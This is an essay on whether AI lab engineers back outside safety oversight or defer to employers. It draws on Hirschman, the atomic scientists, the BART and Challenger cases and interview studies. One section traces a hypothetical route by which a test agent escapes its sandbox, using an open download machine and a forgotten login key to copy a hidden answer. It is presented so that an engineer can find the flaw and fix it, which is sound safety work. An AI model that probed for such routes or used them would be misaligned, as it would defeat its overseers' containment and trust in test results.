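# Are AI engineers a constituency for safety oversight, or do they defer to their employers?

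## What would show that AI engineers support oversight and do not merely follow their employers?

AI engineers are the programmers, research scientists and safety researchers whom companies employ to design, train, test and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many work at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can often notice a dangerous flaw in a model before anyone outside the company can. But they are paid by the companies that outside oversight would restrain, so it is hard to tell whether they would support such oversight or defer to their employer.

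### Who AI engineers are

Research scientists devise new methods and plan how to train new models. Rival labs compete to hire the best of them. Product engineers turn a trained model into something customers can use, and managers tend to judge them by what they ship and when. Safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour and for ways to prevent it. They have the best access to the evidence, but management sets their budget and can disband their team. Contractors rate a model's answers or try to provoke harmful ones. They are often hired through an agency, on short contracts and without shares in the company.

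People who work in AI differ enormously in power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a study of political organising in the field between 2013 and 2019, cites a 2018 press report that specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. At the other end, Belfield places gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The salary figures are out of date and are given here only to show the range.

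Belfield's "AI community" includes university faculty, graduate students, charity workers and campaigners as well as AI engineers. A professor who signs a letter against a lab's plans does not answer to a manager at that lab, so activism by the whole community is weak evidence about the employees within it.

### What safety oversight consists of

Safety oversight means checks on AI development that can delay, change or stop it. The checks differ mainly in who runs them.

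Internal review is the least burdensome form of oversight for a company. Staff test a model before release, and a committee or executive decides whether the results are good enough. Some companies might add an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) proposes that worried staff could contact such a board, which could take their case to the board of directors, which could then engage with management. For this to work, employees have to trust the ethics board and know that it is committed to protecting them, and at least one member needs relevant expertise. In any case, the company sets the rules of internal review and can change them.

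Outside auditors test the model or inspect the company's records. Their independence depends on who pays them and how much the company lets them see. State regulation goes further than a voluntary audit, which a company can refuse. A legislature can require tests, reports or safeguards, and a regulator can punish a company that ignores them.

An engineer may want one kind of oversight and dislike another. Many engineers could trust their colleagues' judgement, think legislators incompetent on technical matters, and so favour strict internal review and no regulator. A finding that engineers support oversight therefore means little unless it specifies which kind. Even an engineer who is completely loyal to the employer could support a review process that the employer already runs.

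### What makes a group a constituency

A constituency is a group with a shared interest in a policy that knows it has that interest and can act on it. Farmers are a constituency for farm subsidies because they benefit from them, know it, and can act through associations and votes. AI engineers are a harder case because their interests conflict. They share the public's interest in not being harmed by AI, and perhaps have a professional interest in not having built a system that causes harm. But many also own shares or share rights that could lose value if a regulator delays a release.

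Belfield uses theories of "epistemic communities" and bargaining power to analyse awareness and capacity. Epistemic communities are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works, principles about what matters, and a common policy project. Bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if it does not agree, while avoiding or absorbing harm to oneself. Belfield attributes the successes of 2013 to 2019 to a coherent shared culture and a shortage of skilled people, and leaves open whether either would last. Universities were producing more graduates, but demand might grow as fast or faster. A move from research towards routine implementation could also make staff easier to replace. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older members' outlook, though university courses in AI ethics might make them more engaged.

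A group could meet all of these conditions and still give in whenever the employer objected, so a further test is whether its members act despite such objections. Deference means accepting the employer's judgement on a safety question despite one's own doubts. Costly dissent means opposing the employer at the risk of one's pay, job or career.

### The terms on which engineers work

Four pieces of employment vocabulary determine what dissent costs.

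- At-will employment is the default in nearly all of the United States. Either side can end the job at any time, for any reason that no law forbids.
- A confidentiality agreement (or non-disclosure agreement) forbids staff to reveal the company's private information. Belfield notes that such agreements tend to limit what technology workers can say in public even after they leave, and the exit agreement that a leaver signs may add further limits.
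- Vested equity is shares or share rights that an employee has already earned. Unvested equity is what the employee will earn only by staying, and someone who walks out normally forfeits it.
- Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. An engineer who thinks a legal release is dangerous does not obviously fit that description. The report also describes coverage of contractors as an open question and notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most of the large models.

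Legislators can protect or reward whistleblowers in several ways. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists bans on retaliation in regulatory statutes, a right for whistleblowers to sue, and payments to people who report wrongdoing. It argues that whistleblowing deserves attention in AI partly because trade secrecy and copyright law can block other routes to disclosure. Confidentiality agreements protect the same secrecy.

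### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this kind of predicament come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. A member who sees an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). Managers can learn from complaints what is wrong, whereas an exit shows them only that something is. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so readier to complain. Voice tends to suffer where exit is easy, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

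*How to design an AI ethics board* describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Suppose the engineer is called Ruth and tests models at an AI lab. The release is two weeks away, and in 6 of her 50 trials the model gave working instructions for breaking into a company's network. The lead thinks the lab's filters will catch such requests, but Ruth disagrees.

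If Ruth takes a job at a rival lab, the release goes ahead without the person who knew most about the flaw. If she uses voice, she can press the lead, appeal to the ethics board or the directors, or go outside the lab. Loyalty could lead her to fight for a fix because she cares about the lab, or to let it drop because she decides that the lead has a wider view. Hirschman was thinking mainly of customers and members, and later scholars of employment pointed out that managers may see an employee's complaint as disloyal. Loyal employees then keep quiet, which looks much like deference to an outsider.

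Hirschman (1980), in an article also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and first published in 1974, decided that he had claimed too little for voice. He argued that people will abandon a car maker over ugly design but speak up about safety problems, because the public interest is at stake and taking part can feel worthwhile in itself. He expected voice to be especially useful where neither the producer nor the customer knows how to get what they want. Both points apply to Ruth, who has a safety complaint about a technology whose makers are still working out how to make it safe. Hirschman also conceded that he had underestimated how much people can lose by leaving when two parties have invested in each other. This applies to an engineer who has unvested shares and years of knowledge about one lab's systems.

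Hirschman suggested in the book that managers encourage whichever reaction unsettles them least. Belfield's study opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the best thing AI researchers can do is "vote with their feet". Hassabis offered this as a sign of researchers' power, and a lab does suffer if it loses enough people who are hard to replace. But he was advising researchers to leave, and if Ruth leaves quietly, she solves the research lead's problem.

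Capasso (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* that exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) are not enough to address the deeper structures of power at work, and that workers can lose a great deal by using either. Capasso is writing about workers whom employers manage by means of AI, so the objection applies better to contractors who rate AI answers than to scientists with several job offers. A contractor who leaves loses the income immediately, and one who complains may lose it soon after.

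### Why only conflict is informative

Suppose a lab announces that it favours compulsory outside audits, and nine in ten of its engineers then say they do too. Their answers wouldn't show whether they believe in audits or are repeating the company's position, because engineers would say the same thing in either case. If the lab instead campaigns against an audit law, engineers who believe in audits should start to behave differently from those who follow the company.

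As an example with invented numbers, suppose 90% of engineers who really support audits would sign a letter that their employer endorses, and 80% of engineers who defer to their employer would too. Supporters are then only about 1.1 times as likely to sign (0.90 divided by 0.80), so a signature is almost no evidence of real support. If the employer opposes the letter instead, and 40% of supporters and 5% of deferential engineers sign, supporters are eight times as likely to sign.

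The absence of a signature is much less informative than a signature that defies the employer. Among supporters, 60% stay silent, compared with 95% of deferential engineers, so a deferential engineer is only about 1.6 times as likely as a supporter to stay silent.

### Ranking the evidence by its cost

The same reasoning suggests ranking evidence by how much the person providing it sacrifices, since few people sacrifice much for an opinion they do not hold. Here is Ruth again, with her examples ordered from the smallest sacrifice to the largest.

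1. She states in an anonymous survey that labs should delay releases that fail safety tests. This takes her a minute. Nobody can punish her, so she may well be candid, but the answer commits her to nothing.
2. She signs an open letter in favour of outside audits that her chief executive has also signed. If colleagues would notice a missing name, signing could itself be an act of deference.
3. She signs a letter in favour of an audit law that her lab is lobbying against. Now her manager can read her name, and so can the next employer. The risk shrinks as more colleagues sign. Anyone who counts the signatures on the letter that AI lab staff signed in July 2026 needs to know first whether their employers minded.
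4. She refuses to approve the test report or to do further work on the release. Under at-will employment the lab can usually dismiss her for this, and she has forced somebody to decide whether to.
5. She resigns, and loses her salary and her unvested shares.
6. She gives her results, under her own name, to a regulator or a newspaper. She will probably lose the job as well, and she may face a lawsuit over confidentiality and find that other labs no longer trust her with secrets.

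The order of the last two is debatable. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) asked current and recently departed employees of Google and Microsoft, all of whom had taken part in worker actions, to compare 37 possible actions. Participants saw four at a time and picked the most and least risky. Quitting ranked as the second riskiest category, after violence. Leaking and publicising ranked in the middle, though participants rated a public leak as riskier than an anonymous one. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and Abdalla let them decide what "risk" meant, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. Someone who leaks anonymously keeps the salary as long as nobody finds out, so disclosure belongs at the top only when the person's name is attached.

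The sacrifice involved in speaking up or resigning also depends on the person. Abdalla points out that being on a visa or having dependents changes the risks a worker faces. An engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her job may risk more by signing an unwelcome letter than a rich colleague does by resigning. Resigning is also a small sacrifice for anyone who can start at a similar salary elsewhere the following month, as Belfield thought many technology workers could in 2020. And if Hirschman is right that people sometimes find speaking up fulfilling, their satisfaction, or public admiration, makes up for part of what they give up.

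Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. These self-reports need careful interpretation, because saying in a survey that one resigned on principle takes no sacrifice, unlike actually resigning, and people sometimes give more principled reasons for leaving a job than the ones they had.

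Dissent shows support for safety oversight only when an engineer takes a risk so that somebody can check the employer. An engineer could also resign over a military contract, over pay, or because she finds the lab too cautious. Each of these is a sacrifice, but none shows support for oversight. Even an engineer who gives up a career to stop one release may think that governments should stay out of AI.

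Deference is harder to show than support because silence is weak evidence. Ruth may say nothing because she has come to share the lead's view and has no doubts left to suppress, because she is afraid, or because she is waiting for a colleague to go first. Hirschman observed that what looks like apathy is often considerable interest in a policy combined with the hope that someone else will make the effort. Calling her deferential would require some record of her doubts, and the anonymous survey is one of the few places where she might have left one. Her survey answers then have to be compared with what she did in the two weeks before the release.

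## What did earlier engineers and scientists do when safety and employer conflicted?

Engineers in other industries faced Ruth's choice long before AI labs existed. Historians disagree about what the engineers' record shows, starting with a failed attempt by American engineers around the First World War to free their profession from business control.

### The revolt of the engineers

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that modern industry would stop without engineers' constant attention. He thought owners understood little of the machinery and held output down to keep prices up. He also thought that younger engineers were starting to resent this, and that a strike by far less than one per cent of the population could end the owners' control of industry.

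In the last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen assured owners that they had nothing to fear for the time being, though readers often take him to have predicted a revolution. Engineers were still "consistently loyal" to owners, who could fire any engineer who disobeyed. Engineers had always worked as scattered individuals and had never met to decide what they wanted as a group. The public did not trust them to run anything without a businessman in charge, and Veblen thought that most engineers felt much the same. In his account, engineers had enormous bargaining power but barely knew it, so they were not yet a constituency. Their grievance was also about waste rather than danger, and Veblen wanted them to run the factories harder.

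Some engineers did try to organise. Frederick Haynes Newell, the first director of the federal agency that built dams and irrigation works in the American West, lost his post in December 1914 and set out to unite his profession (Layton, *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers*, 1962). He was opposed by the cliques of conservative engineers, many of them now businessmen or corporate executives, who ran the four big national engineering societies. In the civil engineers' society, a committee under the board's control nominated a single candidate for each office. Newell turned instead to the American Association of Engineers, which drew on the discontent of young engineers whom employers used as cheap labour. Its membership rose from 2,300 in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920, but fell to 5,000 within a few years. Layton attributes the decline to infighting, the fading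 of wartime hopes for a planned society, and young engineers becoming better off.

Layton's *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) offered a more general explanation. Successful engineers usually became managers, so ambitious engineers had reason to see things as managers did from early in their careers. Those who had risen furthest also ran the engineering societies that spoke for the rest.

The sociologist Peter Meiksins replied in *The "Revolt of the Engineers" Reconsidered* (1988) that Layton had paid too much attention to the leaders. Ordinary engineers mostly wanted better pay and more secure jobs, while the elite reformers wanted status and a say in public affairs. On Meiksins's account, the movement was an alliance between the two groups that broke up when their interests diverged. Layton's own article lends this some support, since it describes older engineers joining the association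 partly to keep younger ones away from collective bargaining. Meiksins and Smith's *Organizing Engineering Work* compared six countries and found no stable way of organising engineers in any of them, which it attributed to engineers' ambiguous, "intermediate" position.

Sinclair (1986), in *Local History and National Culture*, complained that historians knew very little about most American engineers. Between 75% and 80% of those in the main branches did not belong to their national society, and the societies' officers were more conservative than the members. City engineering clubs were more inclined to reform. In 1930 the Engineers' Club of St. Louis staged a comic play about a young graduate who brings his inventions to the local utilities. One company takes his plan and reminds him that he is its hireling. He learns to hide his ideas, bargains over lunch, and ends up as the companies' consulting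 engineer. The audience presumably recognised both his resentment and his ambition.

If Meiksins and Sinclair are right, statements by professional bodies are a poor guide to what most engineers think. But neither the leaders nor the rank and file were campaigning mainly about safety, so the revolt shows only how hard engineers found it to act together. Evidence of what engineers do when they believe their employer is about to hurt people has to come from individual cases.

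### The atomic scientists, 1944–45

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. According to his *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), security officers then produced a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false and went home to Britain, on the understanding that he would not tell his colleagues why he had left, so they did not have to consider his reasons. Writers usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat recalled that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work, and that some who had doubts feared for their careers.

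Scientists in Chicago spoke up instead. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that the committee advising President Truman on the bomb concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, told his staff about the decision. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, then chaired a committee of seven to consider the bomb's use. Franck had joined the project on the condition that, if America built the bomb first, he could give his views on its use to someone senior in government.

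In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues said that they did not presume to speak with authority on policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, since foreign physicists knew the basic science and no country could corner the world's uranium. In their view, lasting safety required an international agreement with inspection or some other form of control, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

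For readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless, they argued that an arms race was coming anyway and that the United States should delay its start until the country had built up a stockpile. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, Truman's advisers reaffirmed their decision on 21 June. In between, they heard from a panel of four senior physicists, among them Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The panel could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Franck's committee had said something similar about itself but concluded that it should speak anyway.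 Military censors later inked over parts of the report. Franck and colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and a censor substituted a milder phrase about considerations of tactics.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then petitioned President Truman. The petition, dated 17 July and with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never read it.

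Compton also had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled that month. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, and 83% chose one of three options that included the word "demonstration". The most popular of these, with 46%, was "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Some respondents may have meant a warning shot and others an attack on a military base. This ambiguity left the scientists' employer free to interpret their doubts, and Compton took the result as broad support for military use.

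The Chicago scientists wanted a strong form of safety oversight, international control of their own technology. They had no effect on the use of the bomb, and they stayed in their jobs. They had more success after the war, when they could lobby Congress in public and helped put American atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army.

### The BART engineers, 1972

Westinghouse built the automatic train control system for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco. Three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, thought that Westinghouse was not testing the system properly and that BART was not supervising the work. They raised this with their managers over a long period, in memos and in conversation, without success.

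Late in 1971 the three engineers bypassed their managers and took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. They also consulted an outside engineer, who wrote a critical report. They wanted to stay anonymous. Helix brought the matter to the board, and the story reached a local newspaper. When managers asked the three whether they were the source, they denied it. In February 1972 the board voted 10 to 2 to back management, and in early March BART dismissed all three.

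The railway opened that September. On 2 October a train failed to slow down at Fremont, ran off the end of the track and injured several people. A faulty crystal in the train's control equipment had turned a command to slow down into a command to speed up. The engineers had warned about poor testing in general without singling out this component, but the accident and the state inquiries that followed made their complaint look sound.

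The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, argued in a brief that an engineer's contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer breaks the contract by firing an engineer for doing so. No court ruled on this argument. The engineers reportedly settled for a total of $75,000, partly because their lawyers expected the earlier denials to hurt them at trial.

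The three men suffered for their dissent, and their case is especially relevant because they wanted BART's directors to check BART's managers. The directors had the authority to act but voted to trust the managers. An AI lab's board might do the same if worried engineers appealed to it. The men also lied out of fear when they denied their involvement, which weakened a legal claim that might have made later engineers less afraid to speak up.

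### Challenger, 1986

Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters. After a cold launch in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C), Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found that hot gas had blown past some of the seals. He suspected that cold had made the rubber too stiff to close the gap. In a July memo, he warned the company's vice-president for engineering that a failed joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, and Boisjoly complained that it had too few people.

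On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol and NASA held a telephone conference about the next day's launch. The forecast was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, and their vice-president, Robert Lund, agreed. NASA's managers attacked the recommendation, but one of them said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so the engineers had briefly stopped the launch.

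Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and gave up when the managers stopped responding. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then voted to launch. When the conference resumed, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody in Utah spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven crew members.

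Boisjoly's silence is stronger evidence of deference than most, because he had put his doubts in writing and argued them minutes earlier. He accepted the decision, at least in that he did not call anyone outside the company that night. After the accident, he gave his memos to the presidential commission investigating it. He said he was shut out of important work at Thiokol, and he left the company.

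In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers had gradually come to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings, disputing the simpler account that they knew of the danger and managers overruled them. According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings. When damage first appeared in 1981, engineers studied it, calculated that there was still a safety margin, and declared the risk acceptable. Later flights brought worse damage, and each time engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule or hide anything, and the engineers who objected to the launch in January 1986 had helped to approve earlier flights.

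She also thought the engineers failed by the standards of their own profession that night, because they could not back up their suspicion with numbers. The numbers existed, but Thiokol's engineers had compared only the flights with seal damage. One of these had taken place at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, and on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above.

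Boisjoly always maintained that Thiokol's managers had given in to their biggest customer. His view need not contradict Vaughan's account, which explains why everybody was used to damaged seals by 1986. Customer pressure seems to better explain why four managers changed their minds in half an hour. Both causes worked against the engineers, who by the end of the evening had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although Thiokol would normally have had to show that it was safe.

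### David Parnas and missile defence, 1985

The Strategic Defense Initiative was President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, earned $1,000 a day on a panel that advised on its software. He had worked for the American military for years and had no objection to weapons as such. He resigned in June 1985 and sent a set of short essays with his resignation letter on why nobody could make the software trustworthy.

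He argued that large programs become reliable only through long use, as people find and correct errors. The shield's software would have to work the first time. Its programmers could not know what the attacker's missiles and decoys would look like, nobody could test it under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war, and an attack would be over before anyone could repair it. Since the United States could never be confident in the shield, it would have to keep its own missiles, and the shield would not achieve its purpose.

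Parnas published the essays and defended them in public debate. He later wrote that none of the scientists whose comments he had sought disputed his technical conclusions, but that they told him the programme's money would be good for computer science. The remaining panel members reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers split the system into more loosely connected parts. This partly conceded Parnas's criticism, but the programme continued until 1993.

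He lost a consulting fee but kept his university post, so he lost much less than the BART engineers did. His position was closer to that of a professor who criticises an AI lab than to that of someone who works there. His remarks about his colleagues are more useful here than his own case. If he described them fairly, they deferred without being threatened, because the work funded research they wanted to do.

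### What carries over to AI labs

AI engineers need no licence to practise. Licensing can give engineers a duty to the public that they can cite when they object to an order, and it creates an outside body that can punish them for ignoring that duty. But licensing played little part in any of these cases. American states commonly exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, and physicists and programmers never needed a licence. The American Association of Engineers adopted licensing as a principle during its boom, but its younger supporters had wanted it largely to cut the supply of engineers. The closest any of the four cases came to professional protection was the IEEE's legal brief, and any professional society could write a similar one for an AI engineer.

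A bigger difference is that sought-after AI researchers risk less by dissenting than the BART engineers, who spent months looking for work. But members left Newell's association as their prospects improved. People who are well paid and easily re-employed have less reason to organise and may leave instead, as Rotblat and Parnas did when each had a university to go to. Contractors who rate a model's answers are closer in pay and job prospects to the young engineers of 1919.

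Many safety researchers joined an AI lab because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it. This motive has no parallel at BART or Thiokol, and the closest precedent is the Manhattan Project. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had started the work mainly because they feared a German bomb, yet nearly everyone stayed when that reason disappeared. An AI engineer who believes that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first may find it even harder to stop, since there will almost always be another rival and no event like Germany's defeat to end the threat. But people who joined because of the danger have at least thought about it beforehand. An engineer with scarce skills could also copy Franck and make a right to be heard a condition of taking the job, although the government listened to Franck and went ahead anyway.

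Vaughan's argument needs the least adjustment. Suppose that Ruth's lab released its previous model after it failed 3 trials out of 50, and nothing bad happened. The research lead can now describe 6 failures out of 50 as slightly worse than a level that turned out to be fine. Ruth may find this hard to answer, particularly if she signed off on the 3 failures. NASA at least had an original design that allowed no damage to the seals, and Boisjoly could point to it, whereas a lab that writes its own limits can raise them between releases.

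The accidents that Boisjoly and the BART engineers had warned about also happened soon after the warnings, and investigators could trace their causes. If somebody uses the lab's model to break into a company's network, the company may never find out which model was used, and Ruth's warning will remain one employee's opinion about a test.

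## Does technical reasoning make engineers allies of oversight or easier to manage?

Ruth's warning would be more convincing if she could show, step by step, how the model would cause harm. That would take mechanistic reasoning, which means explaining or predicting what a system does from its parts and the causal steps between them. Engineers learn it as students and use it daily. It could make them allies of safety oversight, because overseers need people who can work out what is wrong with a system. It could also make them easier to manage, because it keeps their attention on whichever part of a problem their employer has given them.

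### Tracing how an agent could get out of its test

Suppose Ruth's lab is testing an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task through actions such as running commands and fetching files. The agent has to break into a practice server and find a hidden password. It runs in a sandbox, a group of computers the lab has cut off from the internet. Ruth suspects that the agent could reach systems outside the sandbox, and she traces how.

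1. The agent sometimes needs to install software, so the sandbox lets it send requests to one machine, which downloads the software from the internet.
2. Nobody limited that machine to software sites, so it will connect to any address.
3. Training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks. If the practice server proves too hard, the agent may try other routes and discover that the download machine can reach the outside world.
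4. The company that wrote the exercise keeps the answers on its own server, and somebody forgot to delete a login key for that server from a file in the sandbox.
5. The agent logs in with the key and copies the password.

This chain does not require the agent to want to escape. Ruth can check most of it in an afternoon, for example by requesting a news site through the download machine, and she can name the repairs that would break it. A colleague who argues that the lab has run the test a hundred times without trouble can't do either.

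Her third step is the weakest. She can read a settings file and know what the download machine will do, but nobody can read a large model that way. She has to run the agent and watch whether it looks for another route.

### Why the habit could make engineers allies

A regulator who asks the lab whether its sandbox is secure will probably hear that it is. Ruth knows to ask who tried to break out of it and whether the download machine was on at the time. If the lab reports no escapes in 200 trials, but the machine was off in all of them, she can see that the trials didn't test this route. Few lawyers or company directors could spot this without an engineer's help. Parnas raised the same type of objection to missile defence when he asked how anyone could test the software before a nuclear war. An engineer who has traced a danger herself also has less reason to take the research lead's word that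 it isn't there.

Regulation also helps engineers persuade their managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Practitioners in these studies often got managers to pay for such work by pointing to laws that the company might otherwise break. This argument works even on managers who don't share their worries.

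But noticing a bad test does little good unless the engineer tells someone who can act on it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that software engineers objected to their managers but did not tell the authorities. Those engineers understood better than any regulator that the test did not measure what it was supposed to, and they still deferred. They may have feared for their jobs, but mechanistic reasoning could also encourage deference by itself, in several ways.

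### Divided work and divided responsibility

Programmers have built large programs out of modules since the 1970s. Each module does one job and hides its inner workings, a principle David Parnas set out in 1972 as "information hiding", so an engineer can change one module without understanding the others. This makes large programs manageable, but engineers who can safely ignore how the rest of a program works may also come to ignore how people use it.

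Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it. One had built a machine translation demo and expected the client who deployed it to deal with any bias in its output. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. A technical lead who sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry was glad programme managers kept his engineers away from the users.

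Employers were partly responsible for this. One interviewee learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to take part in it. Another said nobody above him had given him time to think about responsible AI. Engineers in this position may have correctly concluded that their employer did not want their opinion.

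An engineer who happened to look beyond her own module behaved differently. A client had asked her team for software to track objects in a garment factory. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. The delay protected the workers from that product, but nobody had to confront the employer, and no outsider gained any power to check it. The case therefore shows that some engineers act on conscience, but it is little evidence of whether they support oversight.

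Modules also hide some dangers from everyone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may come from how different suppliers' technologies interact, and so may appear only once somebody uses the finished system. In Ruth's example, one person set up the download machine, another trained the agent and an outside company wrote the exercise. Each made at most a small mistake, and none of them could see the whole chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that sharing responsibility among several teams and levels of management can dilute it until nobody is answerable. Mechanistic reasoning would expose such a danger, but only if somebody has the job of following the steps from one team's work into the next.

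Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found a similar pattern in 21 interviews in Australia, seven each with people in universities, government and private companies. All the interviewees regarded ethics as a critical part of their work, but they assigned much of the ethical responsibility to the law, their organisation and the clients who commissioned the work, and some of the rest to users and even to the machines. They accepted responsibility for technical choices themselves. One said that somebody else always sets the task but leaves the method to the practitioner.

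Some participants in Orr and Davis's study had doubts about what their clients wanted. One complained that data scientists were told to maximise profit or clicks, with no moral guidance, and ended up placing adverts on extremist websites. The study describes participants who left ethical judgements to clients while criticising the results, which is deference as this report uses the term.

Neither study concentrated on AI labs. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers who work at a distance from the final product, whom they distinguish from engineers at the biggest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. At a lab that trains a model and also sells it as a chatbot, there are fewer steps between the engineers and the final product. But other firms also build products on the labs' models, and a large lab has many internal boundaries.

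### Questions with no technical answer

Ruth can estimate how often the agent escapes, but she can't determine by measurement whether the lab, an auditor or a government should make the final decision on the release. If she thinks such questions fall outside engineering, she may run excellent tests and let her managers use the results however they like. Oppenheimer's panel took roughly this position in June 1945, when it said it had no special competence in political and military questions.

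The sociologist Erin Cech thinks that engineering degrees teach this attitude. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she followed engineering students at four American colleges. *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2014) puts her sample at more than 300 students from a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and a college that teaches only engineering. She surveyed them every year for four years and again 18 months after graduation, according to EdTech Magazine (2013). Her questions covered professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness.

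The students' interest in these matters declined during the degree and did not recover among those who went into engineering jobs. They also thought their courses emphasized ethics, policy and social issues less than mathematics and science. In slides on this research, Cech attributes the decline to three beliefs among engineers: that politics has no place in their work, that technical tasks are separate from social ones and more valuable, and that success comes from individual talent and effort. In *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, an IEEE Spectrum article, she says that a single ethics course set apart from the "real" engineering may be part of the problem.

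The study bears only indirectly on oversight, because engineers can care about public welfare without wanting outsiders to be able to stop a release. But some of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed limited their concerns in the way Cech would expect. One, who did AI research for the military, worried more about statistical bias inside the weapons than about bias in his customers' choice of whom to aim them at, which lay outside his module.

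Nearly half of the same interviewees mentioned privacy law or similar rules in their industry or company. Legislators turned privacy, once as vague as any other concern, into requirements that an engineer can meet or fail to meet. They could do the same with other questions that engineers now set aside. But engineers may then stop at the legal minimum. One of Orr and Davis's public-sector interviewees said that organisations using data always ask first whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about".

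### Dangers that nobody has demonstrated

Asking for a mechanism protects well against false alarms, but it also makes it easy to dismiss a real danger that nobody has traced yet. A colleague could accept everything Ruth says about the download machine and reply that no agent has ever looked for a way out, and she couldn't prove him wrong until one did. Boisjoly had a similar problem with cold O-rings the night before the Challenger launch.

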